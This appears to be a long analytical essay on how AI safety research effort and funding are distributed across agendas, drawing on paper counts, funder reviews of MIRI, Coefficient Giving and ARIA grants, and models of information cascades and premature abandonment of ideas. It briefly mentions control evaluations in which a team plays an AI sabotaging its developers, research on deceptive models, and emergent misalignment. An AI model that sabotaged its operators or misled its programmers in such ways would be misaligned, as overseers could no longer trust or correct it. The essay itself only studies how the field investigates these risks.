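To check the labels, Silva had a model from a different family classify samples of the papers again. The two models agreed on the broad subject group for 85% of the safety and ethics papers in the comparison. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. They agreed much less on whether a paper's safety goal was central enough for the paper to count, with a corrected score of 0.46. The shares in the table are therefore probably more reliable than the total of 2,182.

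Agent foundations accounted for about six safety papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. Its share fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282. Silva writes that agent foundations "almost disappeared", and someone who saw only the percentages could easily think that researchers had given up on it.

### What the counts miss

The two counts differ widely on some subjects, such as control, which means getting useful work out of an AI system safely even if it is trying to sabotage its operators. Silva found two papers mainly about control in six years, but the Arb team listed 22 outputs in one year.

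Much of the difference comes from where Silva and the Arb team looked. Silva left out preprints, workshops, journals, company reports and the special conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, while the Arb team included preprints and forum posts. Control is also a young subject, and Silva may have counted some of its papers as red-teaming or safeguards, because the scheme allows each paper only one primary subject.

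In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) also excluded preprints when measuring how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They point out that preprints haven't passed peer review, and that including them could count the same paper twice, since many researchers post a preprint of a paper they submit to a conference. Those are good reasons for their purpose, but the rule leaves out agendas whose researchers mostly write for forums. For example, one of the ten outputs that the Arb team lists for agent foundations is Altair's essay, which no conference count would include.

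Any share of "AI safety papers" depends just as much on the definition of safety. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers for safety and ethics keywords, had a language model check the matches, and found 2,874 papers purely about safety. Their definition covers work on making any model robust, including narrow ones such as image classifiers. Silva counted only research on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems. Of the papers in both collections that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, Silva found that only 27% met this narrower definition. Another 63% went into general machine learning or a separate class for reliability.

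The Arb team's estimates of researcher numbers are rougher than either count of papers. Their published method explains how they found papers but not how they estimated FTEs, and the top of several ranges is ten times the bottom. They say the figure of over 500 for iterative alignment holds "in some sense", presumably because the teams that adjust a company's models also do ordinary product work. They spent about two hours on each entry and weren't specialists in most of them, though they asked 50 technical researchers to check the draft quickly.

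Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety used only public information and left out private documents and chat servers. To find papers, the reviewers searched preprints for a few phrases such as "AI alignment", collected the work of about 120 safety researchers, and went through a year of forum posts. A language model filtered the links before people checked them by hand. The reviewers admit that, although they tried to include early and unclear work, they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone could already write a paper about. They may therefore miss a group that spends a year arguing over the right definition of an agent, as well as MIRI's private research.

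The review also contains errors. A commenter from the company AE Studio pointed out that the entry on its work gave invented titles to three real links and included a critique that didn't exist. The reviewers have since corrected the titles. One of the two outputs listed for Scientist AI is Bengio's original proposal. The other is a paper on the pitfalls of "AI scientist" systems, which carry out research by themselves. Such systems are close to the opposite of what Bengio proposed, so the true number of outputs for his agenda that year may be one.

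The counts are also poor evidence of the field's growth. The first edition of the review had about 200 links, the second about 300 and the third about 800. The reviewers attribute the increase to searching harder and to the field growing by around 20% a year. Growth of 20% would have added only about 60 links to the 300, so most of the other 440 probably came from searching harder.

Dickens reviewed AI safety to find projects that deserve more attention, but only covered areas that looked promising and "feasible for me to review". Any survey of the field needs limits, and these are sensible, but an agenda that takes months to understand is likely to get less attention from reviewers for the same reason that it gets less from researchers.

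### Why work gathers on measurable problems

Neither count shows why people chose their subjects. There are several likely reasons, but how much each one matters is a guess. If a reason would attract people just as strongly when an agenda's claims were false, it isn't evidence about those claims.

Agendas about current models will get more experiments than agendas about future ones, whichever are right, because current models are easier to access. A student with a small budget can download a language model and experiment on it the same afternoon, but nobody has access to a superhuman system.

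Employers' needs have a similar effect. A company that sells a chatbot needs it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and would pay people to work on that even if nobody worried about losing control of AI. The Arb team lists "most of the industry" as the funder of iterative alignment. Silva connects the growth of red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards to the release of chat models. Commercial demand is decent evidence that these methods are useful for current models, but very weak evidence that they would restrain a much more capable one.

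Employers don't fully decide what researchers work on, though. The Arb team quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything", because researchers choose for themselves. If that is true elsewhere, researchers' own tastes and habits explain a good part of how they are spread across agendas.

One of those habits is working on problems where results can be scored. Silva found that 93.8% of safety papers used automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of ethics papers. About 1% of safety papers studied people, and 0.8% drew on systems in use. A paper could use several kinds of evidence, so some of the 93.8% may have relied on more than metrics. About 97% of the safety papers appeared at machine learning and language conferences, and they may simply follow the custom there. Silva gives no figure for machine learning papers in general to compare them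 with.

The custom still affects which agendas grow. A reviewer can compare two benchmark scores in a few minutes, but judging whether a new definition of agency is the right one might take weeks and end in disagreement. A young researcher who needs publications to get a job therefore has a reason to pick the benchmark, whether or not the definition is correct. The score also may not measure what people care about, as the partly random sparse autoencoders showed.

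Mentors reinforce the existing spread of researchers across agendas, since people tend to learn a subject from someone who has time to teach it. If each group trained newcomers in proportion to its size and grew by 20% a year, after ten years a group of 100 would have about 619 people and a group of three about 19. The gap would widen from 97 people to 600 even if no one learned anything new about either method.

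Theorists may also find it harder than experimenters to keep collaborating, which could be one reason why theoretical agendas are so small and so numerous. The Arb team quotes Abram Demski, who recalls that over a decade of his research, collaborators who began with a common project drifted apart over "matters of taste". Experimenters disagree too, but a shared benchmark lets strangers build on each other's work without first agreeing about the foundations.

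Quick feedback makes an agenda somewhat more likely to succeed. A researcher who gets an answer in a day can make and correct hundreds of mistakes in a year, so the method is more likely to be ready in time. Researchers also discover mistaken ideas sooner. For example, in the new emergent misalignment agenda, researchers train a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour and check whether it misbehaves more widely. The Arb team already lists 17 outputs for this agenda. But fast experiments answer only the questions they are designed to test, and a claim about superhuman systems may be true even if nobody knows how to test it in a day.

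Bad results and informed judgement are the reasons for avoiding an agenda that bear most directly on its claims. Some people avoid a method because they studied it and found a flaw, and their absence is evidence against it. But a headcount doesn't separate them from people who never studied it. Suppose 1,000 people work in the field and 990 of them don't work on a certain theory. If only 40 of the 990 examined it closely, the evidence comes from those 40. It is weaker still if most of the 40 passed it over because they wanted quicker results.

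Even researchers who make an informed decision to switch agendas usually don't do so because their view of the danger has changed. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists both tiling agents and sparse coding among 24 agendas that might help with the difficulty of specifying human values, so someone who moves from one to the other may be as worried as before.

### Outputs per researcher

Ranking agendas by outputs per FTE, which might seem fairer to small agendas, can reverse their order by total outputs. Sparse coding has 44 outputs and between 50 and 100 FTEs, or 0.44 to 0.88 outputs per FTE. The learning-theoretic agenda has six outputs and three FTEs, or two per FTE. Sparse coding has about seven times as many outputs in total, but the learning-theoretic agenda has between two and five times as many per FTE, so the two measures can't both show how likely an agenda is to be right.

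The outputs listed for each agenda aren't comparable. One of the six for the learning-theoretic agenda is a page that collects forum posts on infra-Bayesianism, and another explains to newcomers the motivation for that theory. The 44 for sparse coding are mostly research papers, many of them by several people who also work on other things. The reviewers also allow a paper to count under several agendas and describe every list as partial. With only three FTEs, a couple of extra blog posts would change the number of outputs per FTE a lot.

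A more basic problem is that the count doesn't show whether the papers support the agenda's claims, because each paper adds one whatever it finds. The sparse coding list includes the negative study by Kantamneni and Engels, and the total would still be 44 if they had found a large advantage for sparse autoencoders. Another paper is listed as both an output and a critique. It reports that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

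A large agenda can also leave its central claims untested. The case for iterative alignment, like the case for steering, depends on the assumption that a model can't deceive well without practice, and hundreds of people can work on improving a model's answers without testing it. The reviewers estimate that 30 to 80 other FTEs work on evaluations of deception. Their experiments are much better evidence about the assumption than the fact that 500 FTEs rely on it.

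Hardly anyone tries to prove small agendas wrong. The reviewers list five critiques of sparse coding, several based on experiments. For Scientist AI, they write that critiques are "hard to find" and point to a forum comment and an old discussion between Karnofsky and Soares.

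## What a grant decision tells an outsider

Funders are among the few outsiders with a reason to examine a small agenda closely, because they have to decide whether to pay for it. They can commission reviews and question the researchers in private. When a funder turns an agenda down, other people may reasonably take that as a bad sign, though it is weaker evidence if the funder often turns down sound agendas too.

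Suppose a reader gives an agenda a 50% chance of being sound. One funder (again with invented numbers) has money for everything it likes, and refuses 70% of unsound agendas and 30% of sound ones. Its refusal lowers the probability to 30%. Another funder can support very few projects, so it refuses 95% of unsound agendas and 90% of sound ones. Its refusal lowers the probability only to 48.6%. A grant from the second funder is much stronger evidence than a refusal. It funds sound agendas twice as often as unsound ones, so a grant raises the probability from 50% to 67%. Someone who hears only that an agenda "couldn't get funding" doesn't know which kind of funder refused it.

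### The 2016 review

One decision about agent foundations came with a long public explanation. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. It had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. People can therefore cite the decision either as a grant or as a refusal to give the larger amount.

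The funder found MIRI's work especially hard to judge, so it set up an extensive review. MIRI chose five papers and results from the previous 18 months, all on agent foundations. It favoured work by newer staff at the request of the funder, which wanted to know what an additional researcher might contribute. Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty, and the other concerned how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided up the written papers so that two of them read each one. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss it.

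Most of the reviewers thought the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Kumar. Its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision.

If MIRI had put in many more researcher-years than that, the comparison is evidence that the agenda was progressing slowly. It is much weaker evidence that the method can't work, since a few researcher-years without success barely lower the odds that it can.

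The outside reviewers also never saw the agenda's best-known result, logical induction, which was the fifth item. MIRI hadn't yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano heard it presented in person and reviewed it themselves. MIRI considered it more impressive than its older work, but Open Philanthropy remained unsure until it could study a written version.

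MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. It therefore thought a lukewarm review would be little evidence about its progress. The reviews were lukewarm. The prediction shows that MIRI didn't invent its explanation afterwards, but it doesn't show that the explanation was right, because the reviews would also have been lukewarm if the work was unimpressive.

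The advisers also generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing the danger. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI, meaning AI that radically changes the world, within 20 years. Yet the funder called its low view of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable. Christiano, who had thought about such questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic. The funder suggested that he may have understood the work better than the others, but people also tend to spend longer on subjects they already find promising.

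Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for making a grant at all. It was unsure of its own assessment, valued having some people in the field with a very different approach, and wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem. It also thought MIRI deserved some payment for the time its staff had spent on the review. It believed it could have defended any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year. The grant is therefore about as poor a guide to whether MIRI's claims are true as the refusal of the larger sum.

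### Dewey's 10%

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment. He gave the theory, once mature, about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI.

He first doubted that anyone could describe early advanced AI in the theory's terms. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped researchers to predict, explain or fix the behaviour of a real AI system. Solomonoff's theory of prediction and AIXI, an ideal agent based on it, were close examples, but neither had been useful in this way. He also thought a very promising theory would have won more supporters among AI researchers. These doubts brought him to about 20%, assuming researchers did little other alignment work. He then halved the figure because he thought a different approach, training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, would probably leave the theory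 little to add.

Dewey's point about applications is direct evidence about the method. He thought applications were missing most likely because the approach isn't very promising, but he allowed that too few people may have tried. He wrote that attempts to apply such descriptions to real systems would be very informative and were the most likely thing to raise his estimate. So after 100 hours and many conversations, even the funder's own expert was still waiting for something close to a test.

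The lack of supporters is second-hand evidence. AI researchers might have ignored the work because MIRI was outside the universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style. Dewey thought this was only a small part of the explanation, because the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and had praised some of them. But he was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance for philosophy, though few philosophers championed it, and he blamed social dynamics and poor communication. A few philosophers had studied that work seriously and thought well of it, whereas he knew of no similar group of AI researchers for the rest of the agenda.

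Nate Soares, replying for MIRI, thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He offered the work of Turing, Shannon and Bayes as better examples of useful theory. He compared early mistakes in AI design to a decision from the early 1970s about how the programming language C should mark the end of a piece of text. That decision seemed minor, but it still causes security flaws. MIRI hoped that better theory would help designers avoid such mistakes.

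Dewey asked which failures a particular piece of the theory would prevent. Soares named several kinds, including a system that misleads its programmers, but said there usually wasn't a simple link between one open problem and one failure. He expected a better general understanding to help with many failures at once. This is a reasonable account of how basic science works, but it makes the agenda harder to test. If a piece of the theory doesn't correspond to a particular failure, it's hard to name an experiment whose result would count against it.

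Dewey still wanted the research to continue, and he was excited to fund some of it. He thought other funders were likely to neglect it, and that a 10% chance of significant help justified some support. He also thought MIRI was then about the right size to find out whether the work mattered more than it appeared to. Someone who heard only that the funder's expert "gave it 10%" would probably not guess that he favored funding it.

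### Sorting the reasons

Half of the reasons the funder and Dewey gave for doubt concern the agenda's method. One concerns feasibility, and the others don't bear directly on any of the agenda's claims.

| Reason | Claim it concerns |
|---|---|
| Solving the agenda's problems probably isn't crucial | Method |
| Similar theories haven't helped with real AI systems (Dewey) | Method |
| Few AI researchers champion the work (Dewey) | Method, at second hand |
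| The theory is unlikely to help if deep learning leads to transformative AI within 20 years | Method, given a forecast about AI |
| Progress so far is limited | Feasibility |
| Another approach looks better (Dewey) | None directly; it lowers the value of success |
| MIRI communicates undiplomatically and has little contact with academia | None |
| Few people are qualified to assess the work | None |

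Open Philanthropy did not reject the claim that advanced AI is dangerous. It called the risks "an outstanding cause" and credited MIRI with pointing them out early. Its reasons about method are estimates by people who had examined the work, so an outsider should give them some weight. They support calling the agenda "unpromising" but not "refuted". Reviewers would have needed to find a false theorem or a case where the theory gave the wrong answer to refute it, and Open Philanthropy reported neither.

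### Stars and daggers

By 2025 the funder was inviting technical proposals from anyone. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months and listed 21 research areas. The funder marked eight as favourites, including control evaluations, in which one team plays an AI trying to sabotage its developers and another team tries to stop it. It said proposals in three areas would face a high bar: more transparent designs for language models, conceptual work on the risks, and "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. It advised applicants who could choose between areas to avoid these three.

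In its detailed guide to the areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) placed research on the nature of agency under conceptual work. It gave two reasons for the high bar. The topic had long attracted more interest than its tractability justified, and the funder "may lack the expertise" to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. It also cited this possible lack of expertise for moonshots, along with a lack of clear progress. A project like Scientist AI would probably have counted as a moonshot, since its designers want to replace the usual way of training AI.

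MIRI's record gives some support to doubts about feasibility, but the lack of expertise is a fact about the funder. If its staff can't tell good proposals on agency from bad ones, they will refuse both at similar rates, and an outsider will learn almost nothing from a refusal. A high bar is still sensible for the funder, which would otherwise be spending money more or less at random.

Open Philanthropy did favour some theory in its call. One starred area was estimating the chance of misbehaviour too rare to find by sampling. If a model does something terrible in one conversation in a billion, a tester who samples a million conversations has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A company that serves ten billion should expect about ten such conversations. Researchers hope to estimate such probabilities from the model's internal activity, and Open Philanthropy called this a favourite topic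 for people with strong theoretical backgrounds. It also invited theories of why trained networks behave as they do in new situations, and thought such theory might become more necessary as AI gets harder to test, but it wanted theorists to check their claims against real networks. It also preferred agency research that was connected to experiments, though it accepted that the field was partly about systems that don't exist yet.

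Open Philanthropy warned that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and wasn't meant as a list of the most important research. Anyone who treats the daggers as a ranking of agendas by merit is claiming more than the funder did.

The daggers also make later grant records harder to interpret. A theorist who follows the advice will apply in another area or not at all, so the funder may end up with few grants for agency research without having refused many. Grants are often missing because of a lack of applications. lukeprog (2025), who works for the funder, writes in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that most activities that would help the world through the arrival of transformative AI may have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications.

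### More money, and still many refusals

The funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. But it expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets, and its main constraint is now staff time. It therefore resembles the selective funder in the invented example, whose refusals are weak evidence.

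Sometimes a refusal has even less to do with the proposal. In February 2026, after applications had closed for a call on AI and forecasting, Coefficient Giving decided to wind down the fund behind it. Its *Request for Proposals* told applicants to expect fewer grants than originally announced. Some of them presumably missed out on grants they would have won with the same proposal a few months earlier. In a call for work on AI governance, Coefficient Giving also advised that familiarity with the perspective behind its grants would probably improve an applicant's chances, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff.

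The funder's largest AI safety grant to date went to a group that does a lot of theory. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Resolution, then a month-old nonprofit, announced the $160 million commitment in July 2026. That is 320 times the size of the 2016 grant to MIRI. Resolution explains in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $52 million of the grant depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. It also argues that AI systems can now make real progress on theory, which lets theorists work at closer to the speed of AI companies.

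The grant doesn't reverse the 2016 judgement of agent foundations. Several of Resolution's founders come from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning called singular learning theory to alignment. Neither the funder nor the new group cites a new result about agents. The money available and the help theorists could expect from AI did change, and both could change again without anyone learning whether MIRI's method works.

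Faster decisions also leave less time to examine an agenda. Twelve days after first talking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to set up an AI safety institute. The funder thinks the situation is urgent, and Tsimerman has won a Fields Medal, so moving quickly was reasonable. But the decision is better evidence that the funder has confidence in him than that his institute's research will be sound.

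Shorter AI timelines strengthen one part of the 2016 review. The advisers agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. The head of the funder's AI safety work now thinks such AI may arrive within a few years. If it does, the advisers' condition will probably be met, and the case for calling the agenda "too slow" is stronger than it was in 2016. This argument depends on a forecast about AI and requires no new evidence about the theory.

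### Five refusals, two signals

Outsiders who know that one refusal is weak evidence may still find several convincing. Five funders who judge independently are unlikely to all make the same mistake. But if later funders copy earlier ones, the result is an information cascade, in which many decisions carry only as much information as a few.

Suppose five funders consider an agenda one after another. The agenda has a 50% prior chance of being sound. Each funder makes a private assessment that is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier decisions but not the assessments behind them. Each one funds the agenda if this evidence makes the agenda more likely sound than not, and follows its own assessment if the evidence is balanced.

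All five refuse. An outsider can work out what each refusal reveals:

1. The first funder has only its own assessment to go on, so that assessment must have been unfavourable.
2. If the second funder's assessment had been favourable, it would have balanced the first refusal, and the funder would have paid. So this assessment was unfavourable too.
3. The third funder now knows of two unfavourable assessments. Even a favourable one of its own would leave the evidence at two to one against, so it refuses whatever it found.
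4. The fourth and fifth funders can tell that the third refusal revealed nothing. They are in the same position as the third, and also refuse whatever they found.

Each unfavourable assessment multiplies the odds that the agenda is sound by 0.3/0.7. Only two are visible in the five decisions, so

odds = (0.3/0.7)² ≈ 0.184

which is a probability of 15.5%. A reader who counts five independent judgements calculates

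odds = (0.3/0.7)⁵ ≈ 0.0145

or 1.4%, which is about eleven times too low. Fifty refusals in a row would also leave the right answer at 15.5%.

Early misjudgments can therefore lead later funders to refuse a sound agenda. The first two funders have a 9% chance of both misjudging it, after which everyone else refuses. If the first two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the next two start afresh. With a long enough line of funders, the chance that the agenda ends up being refused by everyone who follows rises to 15.5%.

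Publishing reasons can break a run of refusals. If the third funder refuses but reveals that its own assessment was favourable, the probability that the agenda is sound rises to 30%. The long explanation of the MIRI grant was useful partly because other funders could see which doubts were about the research and which were about MIRI's manners.

The model assumes that every funder judges the agenda on its merits. If the first two had refused because they were short of staff, and the rest mistook this for a verdict, the right estimate would still be 50% after five refusals. Funders also don't decide neatly one after another. They talk to each other and consult some of the same people. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a description of placements with the funder by the research training programme MATS, mentions that writing a section of a call usually involves collecting opinions from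 many outsiders. Researchers then read the finished call for hints about which areas are promising, and some of them will be reading opinions they gave the funder themselves.

The evidence on MIRI overlaps in a similar way. Dewey wrote that the technical advisers' views were probably his most important evidence about how AI researchers saw the theory, and the same advisers had informed the 2016 grant. Someone who cites the grant decision and Dewey's estimate as two expert judgements against agent foundations counts the advisers' views twice. MIRI's leaders, who withdrew their support in 2024, had seen the unpublished work, so their pessimism adds more evidence than another funder's refusal would.

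A funder that makes its own assessment can considerably change the probability that the agenda is sound. If a sixth funder's reviews are right 90% of the time and it decides to fund the agenda, that probability rises from 15.5% to about 62%. The reader who wrongly started from 1.4% would reach only 11.5%. But a dissenting grant deserves this much weight only if the funder was judging whether the agenda is sound.

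### A funder that bet on proofs

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, made a very different choice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that aims to provide mathematical guarantees about what AI systems do. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, known as davidad, whose list of alignment problems the Arb reviewers used. He and others call the wider approach guaranteed safe AI.

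Suppose an AI plans how to balance an electricity grid. People first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe, such as an upper limit on the chance of a blackout. The AI proposes a plan together with a certificate, which shows mathematically that the plan meets the specification in the model. A small, trusted program checks the certificate, and a "gatekeeper" lets the plan run only if the certificate passes.

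The approach relies on certificates that are hard to find and easy to check. For example, a ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction for as long as it moves. Anyone who confirms this knows that the ball will come to rest without having to trace its path. Engineers use a quantity similar to energy, called a Lyapunov function, to show that a machine will settle into a stable state. Finding one for a complicated system can be very hard, but an AI could do the search. Nobody would have to trust the AI as long as they trusted the checker, the model and the specification.

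That condition is the approach's main weakness, because the proof covers only what the model contains. An engineer could have proved many things about an ordinary model of Bird and Layzell's accidental radio without learning that the circuit would pick up signals from nearby computers. In *Safeguarded AI*, a plan from May 2026, the programme's current director, Ammann, acknowledges that people would have to audit the specifications and assumptions very carefully. She wants monitors that check whether incoming observations still fit the model. She also lists as an open question how much AI can help if it isn't itself reliable and aligned.

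The agency looks for projects that could change what people think is possible and that are unlikely to happen without its money. By that standard, it has more reason to fund a project that other funders neglect. Dewey had reasoned similarly about MIRI. Even if two funders agree that an agenda has a 10% chance of working, one could therefore refuse it while the other makes it a flagship programme.

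The programme, which began in 2024, had planned to give £18 million to one nonprofit to develop the machine learning, and had offered up to five teams money for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. In November 2025, close to the deadline, it cancelled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI had improved faster than he expected, and that he now thought many of the necessary capabilities would arrive soon without the programme's help. The agency's conviction in the overall vision was "unchanged". It stopped paying for the work because it expected others to develop the same capabilities, so the cancellation was not evidence that the teams' approach had failed.

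Ammann reports that the £18 million went to the tools for writing and checking proofs. She also gives up one part of the original plan, building a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers, because she now considers timely international agreement less likely. That reduces the good the method could do, but it doesn't make a valid certificate invalid. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and will end in late 2027.

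The British programme has some earlier evidence to build on. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, software with mathematical proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. But the effort needed for such proofs has risen steeply with the size of the software. The British programme is based on the idea that AI can make them practical for much larger systems.

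As of December 2026, the programme's public pages set out plans and calls for proposals but no results that would show whether the approach works. The £59 million in funding shows that a public agency that favours high-risk research thought the approach worth trying, not that it works. Likewise, German and Canadian funding for LawZero doesn't show that Scientist AI is safe.

The grant money may fund a real test, though. In its current call, ARIA wants teams to use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks each system. If the attackers break in without finding an error in a proof, the model or the specification must have left something out, and the reviewers can find out what. If the systems withstand the attacks but the teams manage to verify only small ones, the guarantees work, but it is in doubt whether the approach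 can scale to larger systems.

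## Why a low estimate lasts after the work stops

People who underrate an agenda stop working on it, and then nobody produces the results that would change their minds. A funder who turns an agenda down also prevents some of the research that could have shown the decision was a mistake. Mistakes in an agenda's favour are easier to discover because people keep working on it, and disappointing results pile up until somebody notices, as the DeepMind team did with sparse autoencoders.

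Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on any stove lid again, hot or cold. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) uses restaurants as an example. People return to a restaurant after a good meal and find out whether it was a fluke, but they don't return after a bad meal, so they never find out whether that meal was a fluke.

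Denrell and March argue that the effect works especially against risky and novel options. An option whose results vary a lot is more likely to produce a very bad first result, and people usually do new things badly at first. An organisation can therefore seem averse to risk and change when it is only repeating what has worked.

### One failed trial

A small invented example shows how easily this happens. A research community can put each year's project into one of two agendas. Everyone knows that projects on the established agenda succeed half the time. Projects on a new agenda would succeed 60% of the time, but nobody knows that. At the start, the community considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely for the new agenda, which is called a uniform prior. After s successes in n projects, its estimate of the success rate is

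(s + 1)/(n + 2)

This gives an estimate of 50% before any projects. The community tries the new agenda first, then always picks the agenda with the higher estimate, staying with the new one if the two are tied.

The first project has a 40% chance of failing. If it fails, the estimate falls to (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or one third, and the community goes back to the established agenda. Further projects on the established agenda provide no information about the new one, so the estimate stays at one third forever, about 27 percentage points too low.

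Even after an early success, the community can still give up the better agenda, because it leaves as soon as failures outnumber successes and a run of bad luck can cause that later. The chance that failures ever outnumber successes is 0.4/0.6, so the community permanently gives up the better agenda two times out of three. Even an agenda that succeeds 80% of the time has a 25% chance of being permanently abandoned.

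If the new agenda would succeed only 40% of the time but the first project happens to work, the estimate rises to two thirds, about 27 points too high. This time the community continues until failures outnumber successes, which takes ten more projects on average, and then leaves. Both errors start out the same size, but the community corrects only the overestimate.

One third is a reasonable estimate after a single failure. It still leaves a 25% chance that the new agenda is better than the established one. The error comes later, when someone cites twenty years of low opinion of the agenda as evidence against it, although there was only one project in that time. In the formula for researcher-years without success, n stopped growing when the work stopped.

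Agent foundations partly fits this pattern. Dewey made his 10% estimate in 2017, the year MIRI moved most of its effort elsewhere. That left fewer people to attempt the applications he thought most likely to raise the estimate. It may be about right, but there has been little evidence since then to confirm it.

### Are dropped agendas generally underrated?

If people update their estimates sensibly, dropped agendas are on average as good as their reputations, even with the hot stove effect. Suppose the true success rates of many new agendas are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and a community treats each agenda as in the example. It eventually drops 69% of them. The dropped agendas have an average success rate of 36%, and the community's estimates of them also average 36%. About 28% of the dropped agendas were better than the established one, but the community cannot tell which.

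Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves a more general version. He considers rational learners who take a larger sample when their first results look good, and whose estimates are right on average. When the payoffs and the prior follow normal distributions, most of these learners end up with estimates below that average, while a minority with high estimates makes up the difference. So most people can end up with a low opinion of their agenda even if nobody reasons badly.

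Learners who simply average the results they have seen do worse, even if they never abandon an option completely. In Denrell's example, an option has an average payoff of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner sees two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average is positive and only one more if it isn't. If the first two average +1, the expected final average is 1/6, because the ten new payoffs dilute the lucky start. If they average −1, the expected final average is −2/3. Across all learners, the mean final average is −0.141 instead of zero, and about 59% of learners end with an average below zero.

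A small agenda resembles an option that is sampled one more time. The learning-theoretic agenda, with its three full-time equivalents, still produces results, but they offset a bad first impression very slowly. Denrell also shows that the shortfall grows with the variability of the payoffs, and is −0.705 at a standard deviation of 5. An agenda that seldom succeeds, but would matter a lot if it did, is therefore more exposed to this bias than one that makes small, regular gains. The bias fades as the samples get larger, if someone keeps sampling.

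Denrell and March found that people can reduce the effect by learning more slowly, less precisely or with a worse memory. They also point out that people then persist longer with options that really are bad. In the two-agenda example, a community that commits to ten projects before judging has a 17% chance of then dropping the 60% agenda, compared with a 59% chance of having dropped it by then under the original rule. If the agenda instead succeeds only 10% of the time, the community still runs all ten projects and gets about four fewer successes than it could have had from the established agenda.

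### Scientists who share their results

A real community contains people who disagree, so somebody may keep trying the unpopular option. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, built computer models in 2007 and 2010 to find out when this happens. In the 2010 model, a small group of scientists can use either of two methods, one that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 49.9% of the time. In each round, every scientist uses the method they currently think is better and never tries the other just to learn about it. They apply their chosen method 1,000 times, then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

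The methods are so similar that if one scientist tries each 1,000 times, the worse one will by chance produce more successes about 47% of the time.

Zollman compared three patterns of communication. In the cycle, each scientist hears from two neighbours. In the wheel, one scientist at the centre also exchanges results with everyone. In the complete network, everyone hears from everyone else. After 10,000 rounds, groups in the cycle had settled on the better method most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. Zollman also tried every network of up to six scientists, and the denser ones did worse on average.

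More communication hurt because an unlucky run of results reached the whole group at once. If everyone saw the better method do badly, everyone switched, and no one collected the data that would have corrected them. In a sparse network, a few scientists missed the bad results, kept using the method, and could later show their neighbours that it worked.

Firm initial beliefs can keep scientists from abandoning an option too early, as limited communication does. Zollman gave some simulated scientists beliefs as firm as if they had already seen thousands of trials. When beliefs were very firm, the ranking of the networks reversed and the complete network did best, because the scientists no longer gave up too quickly and needed plenty of evidence to change their minds. Scientists in the sparse networks often still disagreed when the simulation ended. Zollman concluded that a community benefits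 from "transient diversity", meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to test the options but not forever.

His real example is peptic ulcers. In 1875 two bacteriologists proposed that bacteria cause them, and others soon suggested excess stomach acid. Both ideas had some support for decades. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living there, and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. Most researchers dropped the bacterial hypothesis. But Palmer had used a Gram stain, which doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. A silver stain would have shown it, but at the time people used silver stains mainly on nerve tissue.

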